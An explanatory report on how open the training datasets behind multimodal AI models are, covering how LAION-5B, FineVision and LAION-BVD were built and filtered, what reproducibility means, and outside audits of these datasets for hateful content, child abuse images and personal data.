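# Open training datasets and closed frontier models: effects on transparency and reproducibility in multimodal AI research

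## What does it mean for a multimodal model's training data to be open?

A multimodal model is an AI model that takes in or produces more than one kind of data, such as text, images, video and sound. It gets its abilities from training data, a large set of examples used to set the model's weights (the numbers that determine how it responds to new inputs). The companies that build the most capable models, called frontier models, mostly keep their training data private. Some research groups publish theirs and call it open, but what "open" means varies widely between releases. A multimodal model is usually trained on several datasets collected by different organisations, and publishing a dataset can mean anything from releasing the files to describing them in a paragraph.

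### The layers of data behind one model

Most models that answer questions about images have three parts. A vision encoder turns each small patch of the image into a set of numbers. A connector, which is a small network, converts those numbers into a form that a text model can use. The text model, or language backbone, processes them together with the user's question and generates the answer. In *Molmo2*, Clark, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe a family of such models for images and video from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit laboratory. As is usual, they joined an existing encoder and backbone and trained the combined model on new data.

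Each of these parts brings its own layer of training data. The encoder has typically learned from image-text pairs that its makers gathered from the web. *SigLIP 2* (2025), the paper on the Google encoder used in Molmo2, reports a dataset of 10 billion images and 12 billion alt-texts, the short descriptions that web authors attach to pictures. The backbone has learned from text alone. A further layer teaches the two parts to work together, using either more image-text pairs or interleaved web pages, which keep pictures and paragraphs in their original order. The last layer is instruction data, which pair questions or requests with good answers and turn a captioning model into one that people can use.

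Developers can create the later layers of training data by hand. *Molmo and PixMo* (Deitke, Clark and colleagues, 2024) reports that Ai2 collected 712,000 images for the first Molmo models and asked annotators to describe them aloud, for at least 60 seconds at first and later 90. A text model then turned the transcripts into captions averaging 196 words. For instruction data, annotators worked with a text model to produce 162,000 question-answer pairs on 73,000 images. The layer below was the data used to train the models' encoder, OpenAI's CLIP. It contained 400 million image-text pairs, more than 500 times the number of images Ai2 captioned, and nobody outside OpenAI could see it.

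### CLIP and the origin of LAION-400M

*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim et al., 2021) introduced CLIP, a pair of encoders trained together, one for images and one for text. Each encoder turns its input into a list of numbers, and the similarity score for an image and a text is the cosine of the angle between their lists. Each training step takes a batch of N image-text pairs, scores all N × N combinations of an image with a text, and adjusts both encoders to raise the scores of the N true pairs and lower those of the N² − N false ones. The training minimises the average of two errors, one for picking the right text for each image and one for picking the right image for each text. OpenAI used batches of 32,768 pairs, which makes over a billion combinations per step. On ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, the trained model matched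 the accuracy of the original ResNet-50 without using any of the 1.28 million labelled examples that ResNet-50 was trained on.

OpenAI needed new data to train CLIP because the public collections were too small. Two carefully labelled ones held roughly 100,000 training photos each. A third had 100 million, but only 15 million of them had real English titles or descriptions. The researchers therefore drew up 500,000 search queries, starting from every word that occurs at least 100 times in the English Wikipedia, and collected up to 20,000 image-text pairs per query. OpenAI published CLIP's code and weights but not the pairs, and the paper describes the origin of the pairs only as "a variety of publicly available sources on the Internet".

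LAION, a German non-profit, built LAION-400M in an attempt to recreate proprietary image-text datasets. Schuhmann, Vencu and colleagues (2021) explained in *LAION-400M* that the largest known collections had 400 million to about a billion pairs, and that their owners had released none of them. The team took images and alt-texts from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and kept the pairs in which the text matched the image well enough. They wrote that they had "closed the gap to proprietary large scale datasets". Their evidence for this was thin. They trained an image generator for one pass over 7.2 million of the pairs, on a single consumer graphics card, and judged the pictures to be of sufficient quality.

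LAION-400M matches OpenAI's collection in size and general character, but it is a different set of pairs. As *Who's in and who's out?* (2024) explains, the main filtering step in LAION's pipeline scores every candidate pair with OpenAI's own CLIP and discards the low-scoring ones, so the unpublished data used to train CLIP influenced which public pairs were kept. Even so, according to the textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026), most community replications of CLIP rely on open web-scale collections, most commonly LAION's, which now include the much larger LAION-5B.

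### From closed to fully open

People in the field usually rank releases by how open they are. The least open is the closed model, whose maker withholds both weights and training data and sells access through a product or a paid interface. An open-weight model has weights that anyone can download, whatever its maker discloses about the data. A fully open model comes with its weights, training data, code and training recipe.

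The ladder rates a model as a whole, but a developer can publish every caption and question it collected and still build on an encoder and a backbone whose data it has never seen. *AMALIA-VL* (Glória-Silva, Cardeira and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a model for European Portuguese, partly addresses this with a middle rung for releases that combine open vision-language data with an open-weight backbone, where "the language foundation remains unreproducible". Its scheme has marks for open weights, fully open vision data and a fully open language model, but none for the encoder's data. The model therefore earns all three marks even though its encoder, SigLIP 2, was trained on data that is not public.

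Deitke and colleagues had earlier drawn up a stricter chart, which rates the combined model, the backbone and the encoder separately. It also labels training data "distilled" if a closed multimodal model helped to generate it. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. The table below applies the same layer-by-layer approach to several releases.

| Release | Weights | Vision-encoder data | Language-backbone data | Image-text and instruction data |
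|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Closed | Closed | Closed | Closed |
| Qwen3-VL | Open | Closed | Closed | Closed |
| LLaVA-OneVision | Open | Closed | Closed | Open, but distilled |
| Molmo2-8B | Open | Closed (SigLIP 2) | Closed (Qwen3) | Open |
| Molmo2-O-7B | Open | Closed (SigLIP 2) | Open (OLMo) | Open |
| Molmo variant with MetaCLIP and OLMo | Open | Open | Open | Open |

Only the last row is fully open. MetaCLIP is a CLIP-style encoder with public data and weights, and using it did not lower Molmo's performance. Molmo averaged 77.2 over 11 benchmarks with MetaCLIP and 76.9 with OpenAI's CLIP. Deitke and colleagues wrote that they should have made MetaCLIP their default, but they had tested it too late to retrain everything.

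Two years later, researchers again have a reason to choose encoders trained on closed data. In *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), versions of SigLIP 2 take the first six places. With the same language model and image resolution, one version averages 53.12, against 49.76 for CLIP. *OpenVision* (2025) presents an open alternative, a family of encoders with public data, architecture and recipe that matches and sometimes exceeds CLIP inside multimodal models. Even this family depends indirectly on closed data, since *OpenVision 2* (2025) reports that the training captions came from a model built on Llama 3, which has open weights but undisclosed training data.

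Molmo2's data also depends partly on a closed model. Clark and colleagues did not use closed vision-language models to caption the videos, and they reasonably count that as avoiding distillation. But for one set of 140,000 video questions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 drafted answers from a text caption, and annotators then accepted or corrected them. Anyone can train on the resulting answers, but recreating them by the same method would require the same closed model.

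### Forms of release and levels of disclosure

A group can publish a dataset in roughly four ways. One is to host the files, so that every user downloads the same images and texts. Another is to publish only links, as LAION did with LAION-400M. Each entry in that dataset holds a web address, a caption and some metadata, and users fetch the images with a tool that the team supplied. The publisher doesn't have to distribute other people's pictures, but links stop working. *Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?* (2026) reports that only 8.77 million image-text pairs could still be recovered from a pool of 12.8 million in DataComp, a benchmark for methods of filtering web data.

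A more guarded option is to give the data only to researchers who identify themselves and sign an agreement on conditions of use, as is common with medical records. A group can also describe its data without releasing them. *SigLIP 2*, for example, reports that its collection covers 109 languages and that 90 per cent of the training pairs came from English web pages, but it does not provide the pairs.

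How much a description is worth depends on who is reading it. The European Open Source AI Index, a public database that rates how open AI models are, separates four levels of disclosure, and Blankvoort (2026), in *Assessing data transparency*, says whom each mainly serves:

- A list of data sources serves people assessing rights, for instance a photographer who wants to know whether a developer used a particular site.
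- The exact data mixture, meaning how much of each source went in, serves theoretical evaluation of the model.
- The filtering method serves those who want to replicate the work.
- The full dataset serves open-source developers, who can train on it.

Disclosure at one level does not always include disclosure at the others. A team could release a complete dataset without explaining how it chose the contents, which would suit a developer better than a researcher trying to repeat the collection. Under the index, disclosure at any one of the four levels is enough, so a model can count as having open data even when a given reader can't get what they need. Blankvoort adds that if a developer starts from a model that someone else has already fine-tuned, openness also requires the data from every earlier round. Blankvoort also notes that a published dataset may have poor provenance (the record of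 where data came from and on what terms), and that datasets under open licences sometimes contain copyrighted material.

### Three meanings of "reproducible"

Supporters of open data often say that it makes research reproducible. *What Do Machine Learning Researchers Mean by "Reproducible"?* (Raff, Benaroch and colleagues, 2024) reviews 101 papers and finds that researchers use the word for eight different concerns. Three of these apply directly to training data, and their requirements are quite different.

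The strictest standard is being able to rerun the same training. The National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) reserves the word "reproducibility" for this: consistent results from the same input data, code and conditions of analysis. For a multimodal model, this requires the files for every stage, unless the encoder and backbone are treated as fixed and only the later stages are rerun. Most open releases permit only this partial rerun. Saved intermediate versions of the model also help because, as Blankvoort (2026) points out in *The benefits of open-source AI*, they make a reproduction verifiable. An exact match may still be impossible, because different hardware can round the same arithmetic differently. A successful reproduction also doesn't prove that the original result was correct. *Reproducibility in Machine Learning-based Research* (2024) warns that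 the same code on the same data can repeat the same mistake.

The National Academies use "replicability" for repeating a finding with similar data. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (2020), a report on a programme at the NeurIPS conference, also uses "replicable" for work on different data, presumably from a similar distribution or method. Replication doesn't require a published dataset if the description is good enough for others to collect a comparable one, but often it isn't. Raff and colleagues cite an attempt to replicate studies that predicted patient deaths, in which the written descriptions were not enough to assemble matching data. Training a CLIP-style model on LAION-400M is also replication in this sense. It can show that the method works on image-text pairs from the web in general, but it cannot confirm OpenAI's own figures.

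The remaining sense is comparing methods on identical data. Raff and colleagues class this under model selection, the most common concern in their review, at 19.8 per cent of papers. If two encoders differ in both training method and training data, it is hard to tell which difference caused a gap in their scores. DataComp fixes the pool of pairs, the encoder, the training recipe and a suite of 38 tests, so only the choice of which pairs to keep can vary. *Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?* uses this set-up to compare an AI agent's filtering rules with a simple baseline that keeps the 30 per cent of pairs CLIP scores highest. Such comparisons require a public dataset that stays the same. Nearly a third of the links are now dead, so a new score is no longer strictly comparable with one from the original pool.

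### The case for open data and the objections to it

Advocates make three claims for open data as a counterweight to closed frontier models. First, outsiders who hold the data can look for what a developer missed or would rather not discuss. Ai2's *Who gets to understand AI?* (2026) cites several examples, including a study that used the training data of Olmo 3, a text model, to show that paraphrased benchmark questions can inflate apparent progress. Second, other teams can reproduce results instead of taking the developer's word for them. Third, open data increases competition, because universities and small laboratories that could never collect such data can build on what others release, which leaves fewer technical decisions to a handful of companies. Ai2 makes fully open models, so it has a stake in the argument. These benefits don't always occur together. A search tool over a hidden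 dataset would allow a fair amount of inspection but give a competitor nothing to train on, while a dataset too large for most groups to process could help a well-funded rival and hardly anyone else.

There are two main objections to publishing training data. The first is that it could be misused. A dataset collected from the open web can contain private or illegal material, and publishing it gives that material to everyone, including people who want to train a model without safeguards. Schuhmann and colleagues' filter flagged fewer than 1 per cent of LAION-400M's images as unsafe for work, but that could still be up to four million images. The second objection is commercial, because good data are expensive. Deitke and colleagues blame high costs, and the difficulty of getting good work from crowdsourced annotators, for the academic community's struggle to collect such datasets. If a company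 pays for annotation or licences and then publishes the dataset, its rivals get it for free, and a company that expects this may not pay in the first place.

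## How is an open multimodal dataset built?

Ai2 hired annotators to describe images for Molmo, but most large open datasets get their text more cheaply. LAION-5B (2022) uses text that web authors had already written. FineVision (2025) reuses questions, answers and captions from over 200 earlier datasets. Small AI models wrote the captions for LAION-BVD, a video dataset released in August 2026. LAION-5B and LAION-BVD mainly supply material for training encoders, while FineVision supplies instruction data.

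### LAION-5B: filtering the web with CLIP

Like LAION-400M, LAION-5B starts from Common Crawl, which has copied web pages since 2008 and publishes a new snapshot about once a month. *LAION-5B* (Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues, 2022) reports that each snapshot at that time held about 300 terabytes of data from around 3 billion pages. LAION's software searched the snapshots' metadata files for image tags, the code that places a picture on a page. It kept the tags with alt-text, which screen readers read aloud to blind visitors and search engines use to index the page. Some alt-text describes the picture well, and some is a string of keywords meant to attract search traffic.

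This step produced only addresses and texts, so LAION still had to download the images. Roughly 300 small cloud machines did this, each processing 10,000 links in 10 to 15 minutes. At that rate 50 billion links take four to six months, which fits the collection period of September 2021 to January 2022 given in the datasheet for *LAION-5B*. The software dropped images under 5 kilobytes, texts under five characters and suspiciously large files. It also removed duplicates, but according to the release post *LAION-5B* (Beaumont, 2022) it compared only the web addresses, so the same photograph on two websites counts as two images.

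The main filter was the similarity score that CLIP gives an image and a text. If *a* is the image's list of numbers and *b* the text's, the score is

cos(*a*, *b*) = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|)

Real CLIP lists contain hundreds of numbers, but three are enough to show the calculation. Suppose CLIP turns a photo of a dog into (2, 1, 2), the text "dog in the snow" into (2, −2, 1) and the text "free delivery" into (2, 1, −2). A list's length is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers, which is 3 for each of these lists. For the photo and "dog in the snow", multiplying the numbers in matching positions and adding the results gives 4 − 2 + 2 = 4, so the score is 4 / (3 × 3), or about 0.44. For the photo and "free delivery", the sum is 4 + 1 − 4 = 1, so the score is about 0.11.

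LAION removed English pairs that scored below 0.28, so it would have kept the dog photo with the text "dog in the snow" and discarded the same photo with "free delivery". It used a multilingual version of CLIP and a cut-off of 0.26 for all other texts. The filter removed about 90 per cent of the 50 billion candidates and left 5.85 billion pairs. Of these, 2.32 billion have English text and 2.26 billion have text in more than 100 other languages. The remaining 1.27 billion have text whose language is unclear, often the name of a product or place.

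Text can get a high CLIP score without being a good description of the picture. Because CLIP's training data is unpublished, outsiders can't check which subjects were too rare in it for CLIP to recognise them. Schuhmann and colleagues accept that their dataset inherits CLIP's "flaws and model biases". They also used one of the smaller CLIP models, because OpenAI had not released the larger ones when they started. They expect that the smaller model let through some poor matches and threw out some good ones. Measuring that loss would mean going back to Common Crawl and downloading the pictures again, since LAION did not save the raw data.

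The team tried to filter out illegal images, again using CLIP, but warned that harmful images would probably get through, and outsiders later confirmed that they had. It deliberately kept and tagged most of the offensive material so that researchers could study or exclude it. Each released entry pairs an image link with its text, as in LAION-400M, and includes the similarity score and the estimated probabilities that the image is unsafe or has a watermark.

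LAION published these entries under a Creative Commons licence that permits almost any use, while the pictures stay under their owners' copyright. It advised users to limit themselves to research, but the licence doesn't require that. LAION also didn't ask the people in the pictures for consent. In the datasheet, it argues that websites consent through robots.txt, a file listing which pages crawlers may visit, but concedes that the people photographed may never have agreed to the upload.

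### FineVision: merging over 200 datasets

By 2025, instruction data was plentiful but scattered across hundreds of small datasets in incompatible formats. One dataset might pair a photo with a caption, while another might list the coordinates of objects or attach questions to a multi-page document. In *FineVision*, Wiedmann, Zohar and colleagues (2025) gathered more than 200 of these datasets. The team, led from Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets, found them on the company's platform and on code repositories, project websites and shared cloud drives.

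Claude, Anthropic's closed model, did much of the work of converting annotations into conversations. For each source, it analysed the annotations, proposed a conversion plan and wrote a script to carry it out. A human reviewer then checked the plan, a trial run and a random sample of the output, and asked for corrections where the script had lost or garbled information.

The team converted every sample into a set of images and a list of turns between a user and an assistant. A caption became the answer to a request such as "Describe this image", whose wording varied at random. A label recording that a cat is to the left of a dog became a yes-or-no question with an explanation. Datasets about operating computers and phones needed more work because they used different names for the same action. The team translated all the actions into a single set of commands, in which a click's position, for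 example, is given as fractions of the screen's width and height.

After cleaning and merging, FineVision contained 185 subsets with 17.3 million images, 24.3 million samples and 88.9 million turns. The ALLaVA collection contributes about 646,000 images with text generated by OpenAI's closed model GPT-4V. A model trained on FineVision would therefore count as distilled on the strict chart that Deitke and colleagues made for Molmo.

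To find duplicates, Wiedmann and colleagues used a network trained to recognise copies of an image even after cropping or a change in brightness. The network turns each image into a list of numbers, and the team treated two images as near-identical if the cosine similarity of their lists was at least 0.95. They inspected subsets that seemed to overlap and merged some, including three versions of one collection of science diagrams.

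The team used the same method to measure train-test overlap. They compared every training image with the images in 66 public benchmarks, and did the same for three earlier open mixtures. They then trained one model on each full mixture and another on the same mixture without the flagged images. The scores below are averages over 11 benchmarks.

| Mixture | Images | Average score | Overlap with benchmarks | Points lost without flagged images |
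|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Cauldron | 2.0 million | 38.9 | 3.05% | 2.8 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 2.5 million | 35.9 | 2.15% | 2.7 |
| Cambrian-7M | 5.4 million | 44.6 | 2.29% | 3.7 |
| FineVision | 17.3 million | 49.6 | 1.02% | 1.6 |

FineVision's advantage over Cambrian-7M grows from about 5 points to about 7 when leaked test images are removed, so leakage does not explain its lead. But the released dataset still contains those images. The paper's abstract describes "decontamination against 66 public benchmarks", while the body explains that the team published FineVision "in its original form" because a high similarity score does not prove that an image is a copy. Two charts with the same template but different numbers can score above 0.95, while two nearly identical hand drawings can score below that. Users who want a clean version have to make it themselves with tools the team supplies. FineVision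 has the lowest rate of overlap, but it is so large that it still contains more flagged images than any of the other mixtures.

The comparison also has limits. All four models had the same design, with only 460 million parameters, so the result may not apply to much larger ones. FineVision is also more than three times the size of the next mixture and covers tasks that the others lack, so it is hard to say how much of the gain comes from careful curation. The FineVision model was also behind for the first few thousand of its 20,000 training steps.

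Wiedmann and colleagues point to variety as well as size. They measured how the image lists spread out in different directions, with a number λ for the amount of variation in each, and calculated

participation ratio = (Σλ)² / Σλ²

The ratio is 4 if images vary equally in four directions, but about 1.9 if one direction has seven times the variation of each of the others. FineVision's ratio is 182.5 and Cambrian-7M's is 152.7, although the two datasets score almost the same on a related measure of how many directions the images cover at all. FineVision's images are therefore spread more evenly over a similar range.

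The FineVision model's clearest new ability was locating buttons and other elements on a screen. On ScreenSpot-V2, which tests this, it scored 20 per cent without further training, while two versions of SmolVLM2, an earlier small model, scored zero. After all three trained on the same subset of screen data, the FineVision model scored 48 per cent, compared with 24 per cent for the SmolVLM2 of the same size and 41 per cent for the one four times larger.

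### LAION-BVD: video with machine-written captions

Open video datasets have stayed much smaller than image datasets, mainly because video is expensive to download and process. For *LAION-BVD*, Hochlehnert, Nezhurina and colleagues (2026) searched Common Crawl for links to videos. They found 4.7 billion candidate addresses in the snapshots available in March 2024 and kept the 1.3 billion from YouTube, Vimeo and Dailymotion. They tried to download 130 million of these videos and succeeded with about 60 per cent, which produced 80 million videos lasting 13.5 million hours. Their project page, *LAION Big Video Dataset*, still gives 10 million hours, but the paper's figure agrees with its average video length of 10.1 minutes. YouTube supplied 97 per cent of the collection.

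The download took 2,000 virtual servers. Because large video platforms can restrict automated access, it also relied on a residential proxy network, which routes requests through home internet connections.

The team added no safety filter when collecting the videos, reasoning that the platforms already moderate harmful content. This is a fairly weak safeguard because moderators decide what people may watch, not what a model should learn. A family video can comply with every YouTube rule and still contain the faces and voices of private people. "People & Blogs" is the largest category in LAION-BVD, with 22 per cent of videos.

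Few of these videos came with descriptions of each scene, so the team used models to write them. They randomly selected 2.4 million videos, cut them at scene changes and dropped clips without motion. This left 55 million clips averaging 11 seconds. Qwen3-VL-2B, a small open-weight model, described each clip in 20 words or fewer, using up to 32 frames. Audio Flamingo 3, an audio model, described the sound of 10 million clips in 10 words or fewer. A third model, DeepSeek-VL2-tiny, captioned 300 million still frames.

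This pipeline also used OpenAI's CLIP to choose the model that captioned the still frames. The team had several small models caption the same images and used CLIP to score how well the captions matched. DeepSeek-VL2-tiny scored highest and was the second fastest. Speed mattered because captioning the frames took 12,200 hours of graphics-processor time, over five times as much as training the CLIP models used to test them.

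People then checked 134 of the video captions and judged 79 per cent accurate, 19 per cent slightly wrong and 2 per cent seriously misleading. Of 134 audio captions checked, 6 per cent had serious errors. These samples are small, but if the video rate holds, over a million of the 55 million clips have seriously misleading captions.

To test whether the data was useful despite such errors, Hochlehnert and colleagues trained ViCLIP, a version of CLIP that takes in several frames of a video, on LAION-BVD. They compared it with a ViCLIP model trained on a heavily filtered selection from InternVid, previously the largest open video-text dataset. Both models learned from 10 million clips and the same number of training samples. The LAION-BVD model averaged 62.3 on tests of recognising actions and matching videos to text, and the InternVid model averaged 60.2.

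The team measured those scores after averaging each model's weights with those of the CLIP model it started from. Without this step the lead is 3.3 points, the figure LAION quotes in its release post. The smaller figure is fairer, though it may still slightly favour LAION-BVD because the team tried five mixing ratios for its own model and kept the one that did best on separate validation data, but used a fixed half-and-half mix for InternVid, as that dataset's makers had done.

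With the same amount of training, going from 10 million to 50 million clips raised the average score by only about 0.6 points. The team also checked for train-test overlap by comparing YouTube identifiers, and found that 5.5 and 6.3 per cent of the source videos in two retrieval tests had also supplied training clips. Removing the affected test items changed scores by at most 0.4 points. The identifier check would miss a copy of a test video uploaded under a different identifier.

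For audio, training on LAION-BVD gave slightly better results than an earlier open collection, LAION-Audio, but adding carefully curated data to LAION-Audio helped much more. The team trained four sizes of CLAP, a counterpart of CLIP for sound. The models averaged 42.9 to 46.8 with 10 million LAION-BVD clips and 42.1 to 45.0 with LAION-Audio. Adding AudioSet, a dataset curated for audio tasks, to LAION-Audio raised the averages to between 55.5 and 56.6.

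The still frames produced the most uneven results. A CLIP model trained on 300 million samples from LAION-BVD classified 24 per cent of ImageNet pictures correctly, compared with 50 per cent for the same model trained on DataComp and 44 per cent for one trained on Re-LAION, an updated release of LAION-5B. But when the task was to find the picture in a standard collection that matched a caption, the LAION-BVD model's first five results included the right one 56 per cent of the time, compared with 45 and 46 per cent for the other two.

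Most of the ImageNet gap seems to come from the captions. When Hochlehnert and colleagues replaced DataComp's original texts with captions from DeepSeek-VL2-tiny, accuracy with 128 million training samples fell from 40 to 23 per cent, close to the 19 per cent for LAION-BVD's frames. ImageNet's labels are specific names, such as a breed of dog, which web authors often use. The team counted about 141 million mentions of ImageNet categories in 300 million DataComp texts, but 21 million in the same number of machine-written captions.

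LAION releases LAION-BVD for research only and forbids commercial use, which is stricter than its terms for LAION-5B. LAION's *Dataset Versions* lists the 1.3 billion addresses and several link-only subsets on Hugging Face. For the 80 million video files, LAION's *Access BVD-RAW* requires researchers to name their institution, describe their project and wait for approval. A partner, GRASS, then transfers the files and may charge up to $2.50 per terabyte. Hugging Face's *BVD-A-1.7M* sets a similar condition for 1.7 million audio clips, and staff review each request by hand. The terms therefore allow a university to train on the videos, but not a start-up that wants to compete with a frontier laboratory.

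### The choices left to the builders

The cut-offs in these pipelines are judgements, and other teams could reasonably have chosen differently. LAION chose a minimum similarity of 0.3 for LAION-400M after having people compare images with their texts. It lowered this to 0.28 for the English part of LAION-5B, again after people had inspected the results. With 50 billion candidates, even a small change can affect many image-text pairs, and any cut-off favours the subjects and styles that CLIP already handles well.

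Stricter selection doesn't always produce a better model, either. Wiedmann and colleagues had open-weight models rate every turn in FineVision from 1 to 5 for qualities such as relevance and formatting. Training only on the higher-rated turns generally worked no better than training on all of them, so they kept the full set and published the ratings. Whether a filter improves a dataset also depends partly on which tests its builders care about. In research that Wiedmann and colleagues cite, restricting web data to English raised scores on Western-centred benchmarks but made the model worse at understanding other cultures.

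Builders also decide how much checking to leave to users. Beaumont counts an image in LAION-5B as unsafe if the classifier gives it a probability above 0.5. This flags 2.9 per cent of the English pairs, but users can choose another threshold or ignore the tag. FineVision's users must decide what to do about possible test images. They also depend on the original datasets' licences, since Wiedmann and colleagues leave stronger audits of provenance, privacy and bias to future work.

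The way a dataset is released determines who can remove material from it later. Someone who deletes a photo from their website also removes it from future downloads of LAION-5B, because LAION distributes only the photo's address. Deleting a video from YouTube breaks the link in LAION-BVD's public list, but the copy among the 80 million stored files remains. Stored copies give researchers a more stable dataset than links do, but the people in the videos must rely on LAION, and on everyone who has received the files, to delete them.

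## What can outsiders find by inspecting the data?

LAION estimated that fewer than 1 per cent of the images in its LAION-400M dataset were unsafe for work. Within a few months of the release, outside researchers searched the dataset and reported pornography, depictions of rape and racist captions. Later audits of open training data found images of child abuse, identity documents and copies of benchmark questions. Researchers have also used open data to explain why models do well on some subjects and badly on others.

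### Hateful and sexual content

In *Multimodal datasets*, Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe (2021) first queried LAION's search page, which used CLIP to find matching images. Ordinary words such as "Asian", "aunty" and "big" returned pictures from pornographic sites. CLIP's biases could have produced some of these results, so the team also searched the captions directly. The word "desi", which describes people and things from South Asia, appeared in 34,516 captions. In 34 per cent of these cases, the caption or web address contained a term from a short list of sexual words. The share was 28 per cent for "Latina" and 16 per cent for "nun".

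These counts are crude because the word list included "hot" and "adult", which also appear in harmless captions. LAION's image classifier marked only 164 of the 11,782 "desi" matches as unsafe and 9,327 as probably safe. Either the word list matched thousands of harmless pairs or the classifier missed thousands of explicit ones, and the counts alone don't show which. The team also found inoffensive pictures with offensive captions, which a filter that looks only at images will always miss.

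Two years later, Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues (2023) tested in *Into the LAION's Den* whether the problem grew with dataset size. They scored 3.2 million captions from LAION-400M and 12.8 million from the English part of LAION-5B with pysentimiento, an open-source tool trained to detect racism and misogyny. They counted a caption if the tool gave it a probability above 0.5 of being hateful, targeted at a group or person, or aggressive. The rate was 0.298 per cent in the smaller dataset and 0.344 per cent in the larger one. At the latter rate, the English part of LAION-5B would contain about 8 million such captions.

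The paper's main figure, an increase of nearly 12 per cent, is cautious because it compares the top of the margin of error for LAION-400M with the bottom of the margin for LAION-5B. The two central estimates differ by 15 per cent. In absolute terms, the gap is about one extra caption in 2,200. It is also hard to attribute the gap to scale because LAION had loosened its CLIP filter between the two releases, which Birhane and colleagues mention as a possible cause. The results all depend on one classifier, which gave a hate score of 0.90 to a caption claiming that Biden's spending would go to illegal immigrants, so the total includes some partisan headlines as well as slurs and threats.

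More recent audits go beyond samples of captions. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025) covers the people in the entire dataset and examines how bias passes from the dataset into models. *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (2026) audits the LAION-Aesthetics predictor, a model LAION used to select images for a popular subset by scoring how attractive they are.

### Child abuse images in LAION-5B

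The most serious finding came from the Stanford Internet Observatory, a research group that studied online harms. It started work in September 2023, after someone outside the group reported suspicious entries in LAION-5B and said that they had been unable to get anyone to act. Researchers can't simply look for such images, because the law forbids it. Thiel (2023), in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, therefore relied on fingerprints, short codes computed from image files. (CSAM stands for child sexual abuse material.) In an interview with Hendrix (2023), *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data*, Thiel described the method, which had four main parts:

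1. The team took the entries that LAION's classifier had rated most likely to be unsafe and sent their addresses to PhotoDNA, a Microsoft service that compares images with known abuse material and can recognise altered copies.
2. It passed the matches to the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, whose staff are allowed to view such images and could rule out errors.
3. It searched LAION-5B for entries whose lists of numbers were close to those of confirmed images. This produced hundreds of thousands of new candidates for PhotoDNA and for a classifier designed to spot abuse images not yet on any list.
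4. It compared the exact file fingerprints in the dataset's metadata with a database held by the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children.

The search found 3,226 suspected instances, of which outside bodies validated 1,008, according to 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse Material*. The Register's *Study uncovers presence of CSAM in popular AI training dataset* (2023) reported that the team had examined more than 32 million entries and considered the validated number "a significant undercount". Those entries make up only about half a per cent of LAION-5B, but the result can't be scaled up to the whole dataset because the team deliberately picked the entries most likely to be illegal. About 30 per cent of the links it checked were already dead. Thiel told Hendrix that the true number might be two to five times what the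 team found, and called this a gut feeling.

The count was tiny compared with 5.85 billion, but anyone who had downloaded all the images probably possessed illegal material. The Stanford team scanned only LAION's dataset, as Fortune (2023) noted, so other public collections may contain similar images.

### Withdrawal, repair and what remained

LAION withdrew LAION-5B on 19 December 2023. If it had deleted only the links to abuse images and republished the rest, anyone could have compared the old and new versions to get a list of those links. Thiel raised this problem in the interview and concluded that the dataset needed more drastic changes.

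*Releasing Re-LAION-5B* (LAION, 2024) describes how LAION avoided the problem. The Canadian Centre and the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works to remove abuse images from the web, supplied 16.2 million fingerprints of known images and links, and Thiel supplied more. LAION had computed fingerprints of the images in LAION-5B in early 2023 to guard against tampering, so it could compare the lists without opening any links. It removed 2,236 matches, including Stanford's 1,008.

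LAION then removed about 65 million further entries that contained suspicious keywords and that its classifier had scored above 0.95 as unsafe. Comparing the old and new versions therefore produces tens of millions of links, with the illegal ones hidden among them. A stricter version, "research-safe", uses a threshold of 0.45 and leaves out 176 million entries. LAION also removed links to children's photos that Human Rights Watch had reported as a privacy risk. It released both versions as Re-LAION-5B on 30 August 2024, to users who state their affiliation and agree to conditions.

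LAION overstates its result when it calls 2,236 an upper bound and says that it refutes estimates of many thousands. The figure counts only the known material that LAION could identify, and the dataset could have contained more. The lists cover only material that child-protection bodies knew about by July 2024, and the type of fingerprint LAION used matches only identical files, so it would miss a resized copy. The larger removal probably caught many of the missed images, since nearly all the known ones had very high unsafe scores.

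The repair could not change copies that other people had already made. LAION urged them to compare their copies with Re-LAION-5B and delete anything not in it, but could not make them do so. The Stanford Internet Observatory pointed out in *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* that no central authority hosts the actual images of such a dataset.

The repair also didn't change models already trained on the images. Thiel estimated that there were probably thousands of models based on Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator trained on part of LAION-5B. The Stanford report recommended withdrawing those without safety measures where feasible. Runway, a company involved in developing the generator, later took it off Hugging Face, according to PetaPixel's *Major AI Image Dataset is Back Online After Being Pulled Over CSAM* (2024), but this didn't affect copies people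 had already downloaded. It's also impossible to check the images that had disappeared from the web by late 2023, though some may have been used in training.

The repair has been more useful for new datasets. *MONET* (2026), a paper on a large open dataset for training image generators, reports using Re-LAION's safety annotations to remove abuse material.

### Personal data in CommonPool

CommonPool, DataComp's full pool of image-text pairs, has 12.8 billion entries and overlaps substantially with LAION-5B. For *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*, Hong, Hutson and colleagues (2025) downloaded its smallest version, a random 0.1 per cent sample, in April 2025. They used software to read text in the images and to flag names, addresses and identity numbers. Many of the flags were wrong, so they checked flagged items by hand before counting them.

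They found credit cards, driving licences, passports, US social security numbers and birth certificates, some of them children's. They counted résumés and cover letters most carefully. A keyword search found 3,770 possible matches, of which 3,634 could still be downloaded. After removing illegible, fake and irrelevant documents, they had 805 left. For 168 of these, they found a public profile or news report that matched the person's name and at least three other details, such as a job title or graduation year.

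The sample is a random thousandth of the pool, so the 168 résumés found in it scale up to about 168,000 in all of CommonPool. The margin of error gives a range of 136,000 to 200,000, and the paper's headline figure, at least 136,000, is the low end. The real number is probably higher, because the search used English keywords and excluded anyone without a public profile. Of the 168 documents, 112 gave a physical address, and others disclosed a disability, a criminal record or the birth dates of the applicant's children.

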